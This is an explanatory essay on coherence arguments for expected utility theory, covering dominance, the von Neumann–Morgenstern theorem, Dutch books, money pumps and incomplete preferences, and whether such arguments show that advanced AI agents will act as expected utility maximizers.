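# Coherence arguments for expected utility, and whether they constrain the outcomes an agent can guarantee

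## What coherence, dominance and guarantees mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. For each option, it averages these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and it chooses the option with the highest average. Economists use the theory to predict what people do, though its predictions are often poor. Philosophers and economists also use it as a standard for what people ought to do, which raises the question of why people should follow this rule rather than another.

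Coherence arguments are one family of answers. They share the idea that an agent whose choices do not fit the theory will, in some situation, end up worse off by its own standards than it needed to be. In 2007, writers on artificial intelligence used this idea to forecast that a capable machine will come to act as an expected utility maximizer, because it will not keep working against its own goals. Whether an agent that satisfies the theory can count on decent results is a separate question, as a very small example shows, though it is easy to read the arguments as implying that it can.

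### Four policies and two states

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the states, which are the facts outside the agent's control that affect the result, and the policies open to the agent. A policy specifies what the agent does after each thing it might observe. Someone who will hear a forecast of rain or dry weather before going out has four policies for the umbrella: always take it, never take it, take it only if the forecast is rain, or take it only if the forecast is dry. When there is nothing to observe, a policy is a single act. Each policy leads to an outcome in each state, and the utility of an outcome is a number representing how much the agent wants it.

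Suppose there are two states, s1 and s2, and four policies:

| Policy | Utility in s1 | Utility in s2 | Guarantee | Best when the probability of s1 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 or more |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 or less |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 3 | never |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. C dominates D, since it yields 6 rather than 5 in s1 and 6 rather than 3 in s2. This is the only case of dominance in the table, so A, B and C are admissible, meaning that no available policy dominates them. An agent that picks D would have done better with C whichever state occurs, regardless of how likely each state is.

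Choosing among A, B and C requires something more, such as a prior, which is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the states before it observes anything. If *p* is the prior probability of s1, the expected utilities are 10*p* for A, 10(1 − *p*) for B, 6 for C and 3 + 2*p* for D. A is best when *p* is at least 0.6, and B is best when *p* is at most 0.4. C is best from 0.4 to 0.6, tying with B and A at the endpoints. No prior makes D best, because its expected utility is never above 5 and C's is always 6.

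The guarantee of a policy, or its security level, is its worst result over all the states that the problem allows. An agent is coherent if it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function. If the numbers in the table are the agent's real utilities, a coherent agent can have a worse guarantee than one that makes a mistake. An agent that is 90% confident of s1 is coherent if it picks A, for an expected utility of 9, but it gets 0 if the state is s2. An agent that picks D makes a mistake, but it is sure of 3. A coherent agent can also have a good guarantee. An agent that thinks the states equally likely will choose C, which has the best guarantee in the table.

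Dominance, guarantees and expected utility also require different information. Checking for dominance requires knowing only which outcome the agent prefers in each state. Comparing guarantees requires a single ranking of all the outcomes. Expected utility also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella example. Rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, so taking the umbrella averages 5 and leaving it averages 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella averages 4 and leaving it averages 4.4.

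All of this assumes that the agent's choice neither influences the state nor gives evidence about it. Without this assumption, even the advice to avoid dominated policies is disputable, for example when somebody has predicted the choice in advance.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

If the gaps between utilities matter so much, something has to determine them. The usual answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns each outcome a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. The mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z is the lottery that runs X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, in which mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with weight 0.6 on the first, produces (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

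Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not; it is indifferent, written X ∼ Y, when both hold. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over. If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z.
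- Independence: mixing in the same third lottery on both sides leaves a preference as it was. If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z for every Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that X ≿ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Here EU(X) is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of *u*(*o*) times the probability of *o* under X. The function *u* is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

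The proof for a finite set of outcomes shows where the gaps come from. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 10. Any outcome in between gets utility 10p, where p is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. So the 6 in C's row means that the agent is indifferent between C's outcome for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome, which is the same probability at which A overtakes C.

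People contest independence more than the other axioms, mostly because so many people violate it. The best-known case is the Allais paradox. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a simplified form of it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million. Most would also rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first one preceded by a coin toss, and anyone who loses the toss gets nothing. No utility function for money therefore fits both preferences.

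The theorem is a representation theorem, which means it shows that preferences fit a certain kind of formula if and only if they satisfy the axioms. If someone's preferences break an axiom, no *u* fits them, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the person loses anything as a result. It includes no trades, no opponent, no sequence of choices and no rival policy that would have done better. It also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's later theorem, from 1954, derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, but it doesn't address loss either.

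### Representation, admissibility and good results

Discussions of coherence often conflate the claims that an agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility, that it avoids dominated policies, and that it gets good results. With small changes to the table, some of these claims hold while others fail.

An agent that is certain of s1 can maximize expected utility and still choose a dominated policy. If we add a fifth policy E with utilities (10, −5), then A and E both have an expected utility of 10 by this agent's prior, so it can choose E even though A dominates E. Maximizing expected utility is guaranteed to rule out dominated policies here only if the agent's prior gives both states nonzero probability.

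Removing C from the original four policies makes D admissible, because neither A nor B is at least as good as D in both states. But still no prior makes D best, since D matches or beats A only when *p* is at most 3/8 and matches or beats B only when *p* is at least 7/12. An agent that picks D therefore avoids every dominated policy on the menu without maximizing the expectation of these utilities. This is no longer possible if the agent may also toss a fair coin between A and B, which yields 5 on average in either state and so dominates D. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics that links admissible policies to priors, depends on adding options like this coin toss.

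The link to good results is weaker still, partly because "good results" is ambiguous. It can mean a high average payoff under the agent's own prior, a high payoff in the actual state, or a high minimum payoff across all possible states. The agent that picks A at 90% confidence has a high average but not a high minimum. Whether it gets a high payoff in the actual state depends on whether its confidence was well placed.

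### From economics to artificial agents

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro brought these ideas into the debate about advanced AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems will converge on the rational agent of economics. In a talk the same autumn, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said it is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated origin will obey a particular list of axioms. Omohundro thought it was a stronger argument that disobeying them leads to losses, and so rebuilt the case on "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. For example, an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel.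 On this account, an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that real situations expose. Omohundro recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this habit only if such bumpers had been common. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to find and remove weaknesses that nothing has exploited yet.

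Within weeks, Omohundro was presenting vulnerability to loss as part of the theorem itself. In the *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he gave the basic content of the expected utility theorem as the claim that an agent which does not act as an expected utility maximizer is open to losing resources for nothing. He said nearly the same in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A later LessWrong post, *AI prediction case study 5*, credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that other agents, or the environment, can exploit any decision process that does not maximize expected utility, though it adds that this would not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that such processes can be exploited, so that claim needs a separate argument.

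Yudkowsky wrote his essay to convey that argument to general readers. It opens with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and who pays a penny to start a round of swaps that ends with the original slice. In another example, which needs no trading partner, a hospital administrator with $100 million wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator's spending doesn't fit some consistent price per life, reallocating the same money could save more people (leaving aside options too large for the budget). The administrator need not have a price in mind, as long as the choices are consistent with one.

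The essay also extends dominance from states to goods. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, and for anyone who likes apples, that is worse than not trading. This comparison has the same form as the one in the table, with kinds of fruit in place of states.

Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. Yudkowsky defers to the complete class theorem for the real argument that an agent choosing under uncertainty must weight utilities by something like probabilities, but admits to not knowing how to demonstrate it simply.

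### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Elliott Thornley set the reasoning out as a syllogism in order to attack it. In the version given by Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, with "policy" for Thornley's "strategy", it runs:

1. There are coherence theorems, to the effect that unless an agent is representable as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue policies that some other available policy dominates.
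2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated policies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

"Liable" here means only that every agent that can't be represented in this way will pursue a dominated policy in at least one situation, which may never arise. Thornley holds that premise 1 is false even on this weak reading. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern dominated policies. Dutch book arguments do, since they are about sets of bets that lose whatever happens, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley finds that Omohundro's own derivation overlooks completeness and so treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked all options.

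A critic replied under the essay that the dispute was over a word, since any theorem showing that agents that follow certain principles must have a certain property counts as a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* does use the term both for results that attach a penalty to incoherence and for results that map coherent behavior onto a mathematical structure. Thornley answered that people may use the label as they like, but premise 1 needs theorems with a penalty. That seems right, because a theorem without a penalty cannot by itself connect refusing to accept losses with maximizing expected utility.

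*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) starts from the premises that a separate argument from exploitation (the offer of a series of trades that ends in a sure loss) supports each of the four axioms, and that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. It follows that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms. Bales uses the representation theorem only for the next step, to show that an agent satisfying the axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales adds the premise that knowing this would help anyone predict what the AI does, because the conclusion would otherwise be of no use. The argument is weak on continuity, because nobody has produced an exploitation argument for that axiom. The closest is the case of an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome however tiny its probability, which may be foolish but is not a sure loss.

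Neither version has a premise about how well the agent must do. If all of Thornley's premises are true, a very advanced agent choosing among the four policies in the table will choose A, B or C, but not D. Whether that choice guarantees it 6 or guarantees it nothing depends on its prior, and none of the premises concerns the prior.

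## How bets and trades can produce a sure loss

Thornley's first premise requires theorems that attach a penalty to incoherence, and the oldest results of that kind are about betting. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Whoever sells it both tickets collects 1.10 and pays out 1, whatever the weather. The agent has accepted a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and it could have worked out beforehand that it would lose 0.10.

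The agent also faces a sure loss if its prices add up to less than 1 and it sells at the same prices at which it buys. If it values the two tickets at 0.40 and 0.50, a customer can buy both for 0.90 and collect 1, so the agent loses 0.10. It avoids a sure loss only if its prices add up to exactly 1.

The example assumes that the agent will pay as much for two tickets together as the sum of what it would pay for each alone. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, lists this "package principle" among the premises of the argument. An agent that has already paid 0.60 for the rain ticket could decide that the other ticket is now worth only 0.40 to it, and would then lose nothing. Assuming fixed prices is reasonable for small sums but less so for large ones, since a second loss of $10,000 may hurt more than the first.

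### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result in 1931. For each of a finite number of events, the agent names a price *p*ⱼ at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. An opponent then chooses the stakes *s*ⱼ, the number of tickets the agent buys for each event, with a negative number meaning that it sells. Let *w*ⱼ be 1 if event *j* happens in state *w*, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's gain in state *w* is the sum of *s*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) over all the events.

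The theorem is a pair of alternatives. As Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, presents it, precisely one of them holds for any list of prices:

- There are stakes for which the agent's gain is negative in every state.
- The prices are probabilities. There is a way to give every state a weight of 0 or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the price of each event equals the total weight of the states in which it happens.

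The proof is easiest to see geometrically. The agent's prices for the two tickets form the point (0.60, 0.50). Each state is also a point, with rain at (1, 0) and no rain at (0, 1). The weighted averages of these two states fill the straight line between them. With more events and states, they fill a solid shape with flat sides. A list of prices lies in this shape exactly when the prices are probabilities, because the weights in the average are the probabilities of the states.

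Suppose the price point *p* lies outside the shape, and let *q* be the point of the shape nearest to it. For the rain tickets, *q* is (0.55, 0.45). The opponent sets the stakes to *p* − *q*, which is (0.05, 0.05). No part of the shape lies on *p*'s side of the plane through *q* perpendicular to *p* − *q* (a "separating hyperplane"), so the agent loses at least the squared distance from *p* to *q* in every state. Here that distance squared is 0.005, and multiplying the stakes by 20 gives the earlier loss of 0.10.

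If *p* lies inside the shape, no stakes can produce a sure loss. The agent's average gain over the states, using the weights that produce *p*, is always 0, so the gains cannot all be negative. Mundici reaches the same conclusion using Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, and notes that de Finetti proved both directions himself.

How much this demands of an agent depends on what counts as a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions of the rule about which statements must have probability 1: the truths of propositional logic, all logical truths, or all necessary truths. On the widest version, someone who pays 0.50 for a ticket on a false statement of arithmetic has accepted a sure loss, even if nobody yet knows the statement is false.

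The theorem still allows some bad bets. An agent certain of rain will pay 1 for the rain ticket. Its prices are probabilities, yet it breaks even if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. This is the agent from the earlier table that picked E although A dominates E. The M-Phi post mistakenly states the theorem in a form that excludes such bets. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* discusses the remedy, a stricter condition that goes back to Abner Shimony and John Kemeny and forbids any set of bets that might lose and cannot win. With finitely many states, satisfying this condition means giving every state a probability above 0.

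The same paper remarks that, oddly, the prices that protect a bookmaker from a sure loss under de Finetti's condition also rule out a sure profit, because reversing every stake turns one into the other. So an agent that bets at its own coherent prices can never guarantee itself more than 0, and it can guarantee 0 by not betting.

### Coherent prices that lose money

Dutch books can also involve bets at different times. Suppose the agent values the rain ticket at 0.50 today. Tomorrow it will hear one of two forecasts, and it plans to value the ticket at 0.60 after one and 0.70 after the other. An opponent buys the ticket from it today for 0.50 and sells it back tomorrow for 0.60 or 0.70, so the agent loses at least 0.10. To avoid a sure loss, the agent must set today's price at a weighted average of the prices it plans to use tomorrow. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*,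 this condition, together with certainty about whatever the agent has learned, is equivalent to the usual updating rule, which replaces the old probabilities with the probabilities conditional on the evidence.

An agent can pass all of these tests and still lose heavily. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and an agent always pays 0.90 for a ticket on it. As long as the agent values the opposite ticket at 0.10, its prices are probabilities and nobody can make a Dutch book against it. But the ticket returns 0.10 on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.80 per bet, or about 800 over a thousand bets. The agent may not learn from these losses either. If its prior treats the trials as independent, each with a probability of 0.90, updating by the standard rule leaves its price at 0.90 however many times it loses.

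A modified argument does apply to some agents like this one. If the agent knows which objective chances are possible, and its prices are not a weighted average of them, then there is a set of bets for which it will pay more than the expected value, whichever of those chances is the true one. But this is not a Dutch book, because the event might happen every time. The M-Phi post therefore adds the premise that paying more than the objective expected value is irrational. The argument does not rule out paying 0.90 for an agent with no information about the chances.

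### Money pumps for cyclic preferences

The counterpart of a Dutch book for preferences is the money pump, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to defend all of expected utility theory with it. The book opens with a candidate for a university job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, but prefers C to A because that difference is large. The dean has just handed over contract A, and proceeds as follows:

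1. The candidate pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. The candidate pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. The candidate pays $20 to exchange B for A.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

People can have cyclic preferences for understandable reasons. Someone who wants to limit their sugar and can't taste the difference a single lump makes might prefer one lump in their coffee to two, and two to three. They might also prefer three lumps to one, because they can taste that difference.

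The candidate in the story judges each exchange as though it were the only one, which decision theorists call myopic choice. This makes the example a weak argument. Anyone can lose money to a person who knows more, so the loss is a sign of irrationality only if the candidate knew about all the offers in advance. A candidate who did know could reason backward from the last offer. They would trade B for A at the third offer, so accepting B at the second would lead to A at a total cost of $60. That is worse than keeping C, so they would refuse B. Knowing that they would keep C, the candidate accepts it at the first offer and ends up with a job they like better than the original.

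If the dean has a fourth offer, from A to C again, the same reasoning leads the candidate to refuse the first. The candidate would take the fourth offer, so would refuse the third, and so would take the second. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to B, and the candidate prefers A, which they already have.

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against agents who reason backward, by repeating the offers they turn down. However, it assumes that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally later, even at a point it could reach only by acting irrationally, where it would have evidence against that trust. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes this assumption. In this version, the agent starts with A and knows that it will get up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading. Let A− be A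 minus a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses, it ends up with | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: exchange A for A− | A− | B | accept |
| 2: exchange A for B | B | C | accept |
| 3: exchange A for C | C | A | accept |

The table reads from the bottom up. At the third offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first is then a choice between A− and B, and the agent takes A−. It has paid for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

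Each accepted offer ends the trading, so the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose a rational agent could reach the third offer, where it would take C. Then its choice at the second offer was between B and C, and refusing B was a mistake. So only an agent that has made a mistake can reach the third offer, and a similar step shows that refusing the first offer is also a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000 for what it already had.

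The agent might object that paying at the first offer was its best option, given what it would do later. Gustafsson agrees, but the argument is against the agent's preferences. The only reason the agent can't count on itself to refuse the later offers is that those preferences run in a circle.

### A pump for violations of independence

A similar pump works on preferences that violate independence, such as the simplified Allais choices described earlier. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain (A) to a one-half chance of $3 million (B), but prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million because it now risks getting nothing either way. As in the earlier example, the second choice is the first one preceded by a chance of getting nothing, which here is one third.

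To build the pump, let E be an event with probability two thirds. The agent starts with a ticket that yields the gamble B if E happens, which gives it a one-third chance of $3 million overall. It then faces this decision tree:

```
Offer 1: pay $100 to cancel offer 2?
|
+-- pay ------ E happens (2/3): gamble B, less $100
|         |
|         +--- E fails (1/3):   nothing, less $100
|
+-- refuse --- E happens (2/3): Offer 2: exchange B for A?
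          |                       +-- exchange: $1 million
          |                       +-- keep:     gamble B
          |
          +--- E fails (1/3):   nothing
```

At offer 2 the agent would hold B and would exchange it for A, which it prefers. Looking ahead from offer 1, it therefore sees that refusing would leave it with a two-thirds chance of $1 million. Paying $100 would give it a one-third chance of $3 million instead. If it prefers that chance despite the fee, it pays. But it could have had the same chance without paying by refusing both offers.

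What happens here depends on how the agent makes decisions that are spread over time. A naive chooser picks the policy whose prospects it likes best at the start and takes the first step, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and treats the prediction as a fact about the tree, as in the backward reasoning above. A resolute chooser picks the policy it likes best and then keeps to it, even at points where it would otherwise have chosen differently. In this tree they end up with three different policies. Each column of results has a probability of one third:

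| Policy | E happens, B wins | E happens, B loses | E fails | Chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $2,999,900 | −$100 | −$100 | sophisticated |
| Refuse, then exchange | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | naive |
| Refuse, then keep B | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 | resolute |

Only the sophisticated chooser follows a dominated policy. It might still become a multimillionaire, since the "sure loss" means that it ends up $100 worse off in every state than it would have under the third policy. The naive chooser plans to refuse twice, changes its mind at offer 2, and ends up with the prospect it ranked last at the beginning, but no policy on the list dominates the one it followed. Foresight does not always determine whether a chooser loses. A naive chooser with cyclic preferences can make all three of the dean's exchanges, because at each step it is following some policy that looked acceptable.

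Even for sophisticated choosers, the pump establishes less than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. It shows that a preference must not reverse when the agent mixes in a third prospect, but the theorem also requires that the agent not become indifferent. Gustafsson derives this stronger condition using completeness, transitivity, and the principle that a lottery gets worse when a worse prize replaces one of its prizes. The argument for independence therefore relies on completeness and transitivity, and the argument for transitivity itself relies on completeness. Both arguments thus depend heavily on a separate and much-disputed pump against incomplete preferences.

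Continuity is the last axiom in the chain and the weak point here, as it was for Bales. An agent can violate it by always taking the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome and considering the next-worst outcome only to break ties. If its preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive, this agent satisfies the other three axioms. Gustafsson, who cites an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk, accepts that nobody can pump it for a certain loss. For this case, the book offers a weaker principle, which rules out paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds.

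### What the pumps assume

Gustafsson is unusually careful to set out what each argument depends on. For the independence pump, the assumptions are these:

- The agent knows the whole tree in advance, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
- It reasons backward, at least from points that it can reach without acting irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free.
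- If an agent strictly prefers one prospect to another, it would pay some small amount, however small, and still prefer the first.
- Decision-Tree Separability holds: whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach from there.
- The tree is a possible situation.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

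The first assumption excludes agents who don't know what offers may come. Most of the controversy is about separability, because resolute choosers reject this assumption. Under separability, an agent may remember everything, but its memories may not alter how it ranks the remaining options. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore overstates a little when it says that separability deprives agents of their memory. For a resolute chooser, though, the effect is much the same as losing its memory, since its reason for keeping B at offer 2 is a policy it adopted at offer 1.

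The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in the 1980s as an alternative to backward reasoning. In reply, Gustafsson asks how a resolute agent manages to keep B when it prefers A. Acting against its own preference would be irrational, because its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. McClennen's side can answer that being resolute got the agent a better prospect. Gustafsson responds that this was a good reason at offer 1 but is no reason at offer 2, where the agent can get what it prefers by abandoning the policy.

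The agent may change its preferences when it adopts the policy, so that it no longer wants A. It then avoids the loss by giving up the preferences that are irrational according to the argument, so the argument has succeeded. Alternatively, the agent may make itself unable to accept offer 2. In that case, the tree omits the agent's option to bind itself, and an exploiter could present a tree in which that option is too expensive to be worth taking.

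The agent might also care about keeping to its policies, which would make B after keeping to a policy a different outcome from plain B. History does sometimes matter, as in the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. If the coin favors Abigail, she wants Abigail to have the treat and doesn't want to toss again. Gustafsson says that getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. But if agents may always redescribe outcomes like this, no pattern of choices will violate an axiom. Gustafsson therefore allows two outcomes to count as different only if rationality does not require indifference between them, and argues that it does require indifference to whether one has kept to an old policy for its own sake. In an online exchange about a related pump,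 Gustafsson said that once a better option is gone, the agent should not be concerned that it could have had it.

This rule keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but it also limits what an agent may care about. Coherence was supposed to concern only how preferences fit together, and Gustafsson acknowledges that the rule departs from this purely formal approach.

These replies also concern whether the resolute agent is rational, and they give no reason to think it loses anything. In the tree above, the agent gets its one-third chance of $3 million for free, and no available policy dominates its own. If someone offers it A or B with no history behind the choice, it takes the $1 million. No single utility function for money fits both decisions. So the agent violates independence without following a dominated policy in these situations, and Thornley's first premise would need to rule that out.

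### What exploitability shows

Defenders of these arguments have long said that their point doesn't depend on the agent meeting someone like the dean in the story. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to do business with them. According to Lewis, a Dutch book shows that the agent has two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky. For example, the agent with the rain tickets values the pair at 1.10 when it judges them one at a time, but when it judges them together, it can see that they are worth exactly 1.

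Lewis's reading works well when the agent holds both opinions, but it can't be used against an agent that lowers its price for the second ticket once it has the first, because that agent values the pair at 1 either way.

The corresponding idea for preferences is that cycles are defective even when nobody is trading. In a 2013 paper, Gustafsson had the candidate choose once from all three contracts. Whichever one the candidate takes, they prefer another, so their preferences don't settle the choice. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone wants from a set of three. Levy uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is the mountains. With all three on offer, he can happily go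 to Rome, which he considers cultured. One might answer that staying home as a coward and staying home for a rest are different outcomes, so Maurice has no cycle. Levy replies that even when people treat the outcomes as the same, their preferences between pairs need not determine what they want from all three, because having three options may itself affect what they want.

Another objection, from some people who otherwise favor expected utility, is that the arguments are about the wrong decisions. A belief isn't the same as a willingness to bet, and most agents will never face the bets and trades in question. If the reason to be coherent is that it leads to better results, a loss in an imaginary game is no reason to act differently in real situations. Money pumps can have practical counterparts. For example, someone who keeps switching between three flavors of ice cream loses time and may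 never eat any. But an agent that notices the delay can take it into account like any other loss and stop switching.

Gustafsson replies with the last assumption on the list, that whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck. On this view, an agent with cyclic preferences that never meets an exploiter has merely been lucky, so how likely the pump is to occur is irrelevant. The reply is consistent, but it gives up any claim about results. Gustafsson says explicitly in the book that the argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects. Someone forecasting what a machine will do needs a claim about results, because a weakness that does no harm in practice can survive, like the habit of Omohundro's bird.

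Paying for what one could have kept is also a narrower fault than following a dominated policy, as one of Gustafsson's cases shows. An exploiter offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent may stop at any time and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a penalty. An agent with ordinary preferences for money, which are consistent with expected utility, can avoid the penalty by looking ahead and stopping somewhere. But wherever it stops, it would have had more by stopping one trade later, so every policy open to it is dominated, however coherent the agent is. For this reason, Gustafsson counts exploitation, but not the loss of a sure benefit, as a sign of irrationality.

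## Whether avoiding sure loss requires complete preferences

Gustafsson's pumps against intransitive preferences and against violations of independence both assume completeness, meaning that the agent can rank any two options. Much of the case for expected utility therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, describes real life inaccurately, but that unlike them it is hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

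### The sweetening test

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, it ranks the options as exactly equal. If it has a preferential gap, it doesn't rank either one as at least as good as the other. Watching the agent choose between just these two options won't reveal which is the case, because it may pick either option in both cases.

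Thornley distinguishes being indifferent between two options from not ranking them at all by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. They prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so they can't have been indifferent between the egg and the album. Thornley also uses this example to answer the argument that an agent's preferences must be complete because it always has to choose something. A person can pick the album arbitrarily without ranking it against the egg.

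Gustafsson stipulates that a gap between two options survives at least some small worsening, or "souring", of one of them. Otherwise the distinction between gaps and ties would have no practical effect, since relabeling all of an expected utility maximizer's ties as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit.

However, the test relies on transitivity. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1, but who prefers not to pay the dollar. This person has no gaps in their preferences but responds to the test as the album's owner does. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. Gustafsson responds that indifference that persists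 despite the $1 cost leaves a person open to the same money pump as a gap does.

Completeness also doesn't require an agent to store a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so an agent with complete preferences can work out each ranking when it's needed, as a calculator does with sums.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

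Let A be the egg, B the album, A− the egg minus a dollar, and A+ the egg plus a dollar. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the other three.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest pump against such an agent in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent holds A and knows in advance what it can do:

1. It may exchange A for B. If it refuses, the trading ends.
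2. If it accepted, it may then exchange B for A−.

Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but an agent that makes both has paid a dollar for an egg it started with. The pump is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences don't require it to accept the exchanges. Gustafsson notes that this also makes the pump a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

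In the single-sweetening case, the second offer is A+ instead of A−. Here the mistake is to refuse and keep A, because accepting both offers would have given the agent the same egg plus a dollar.

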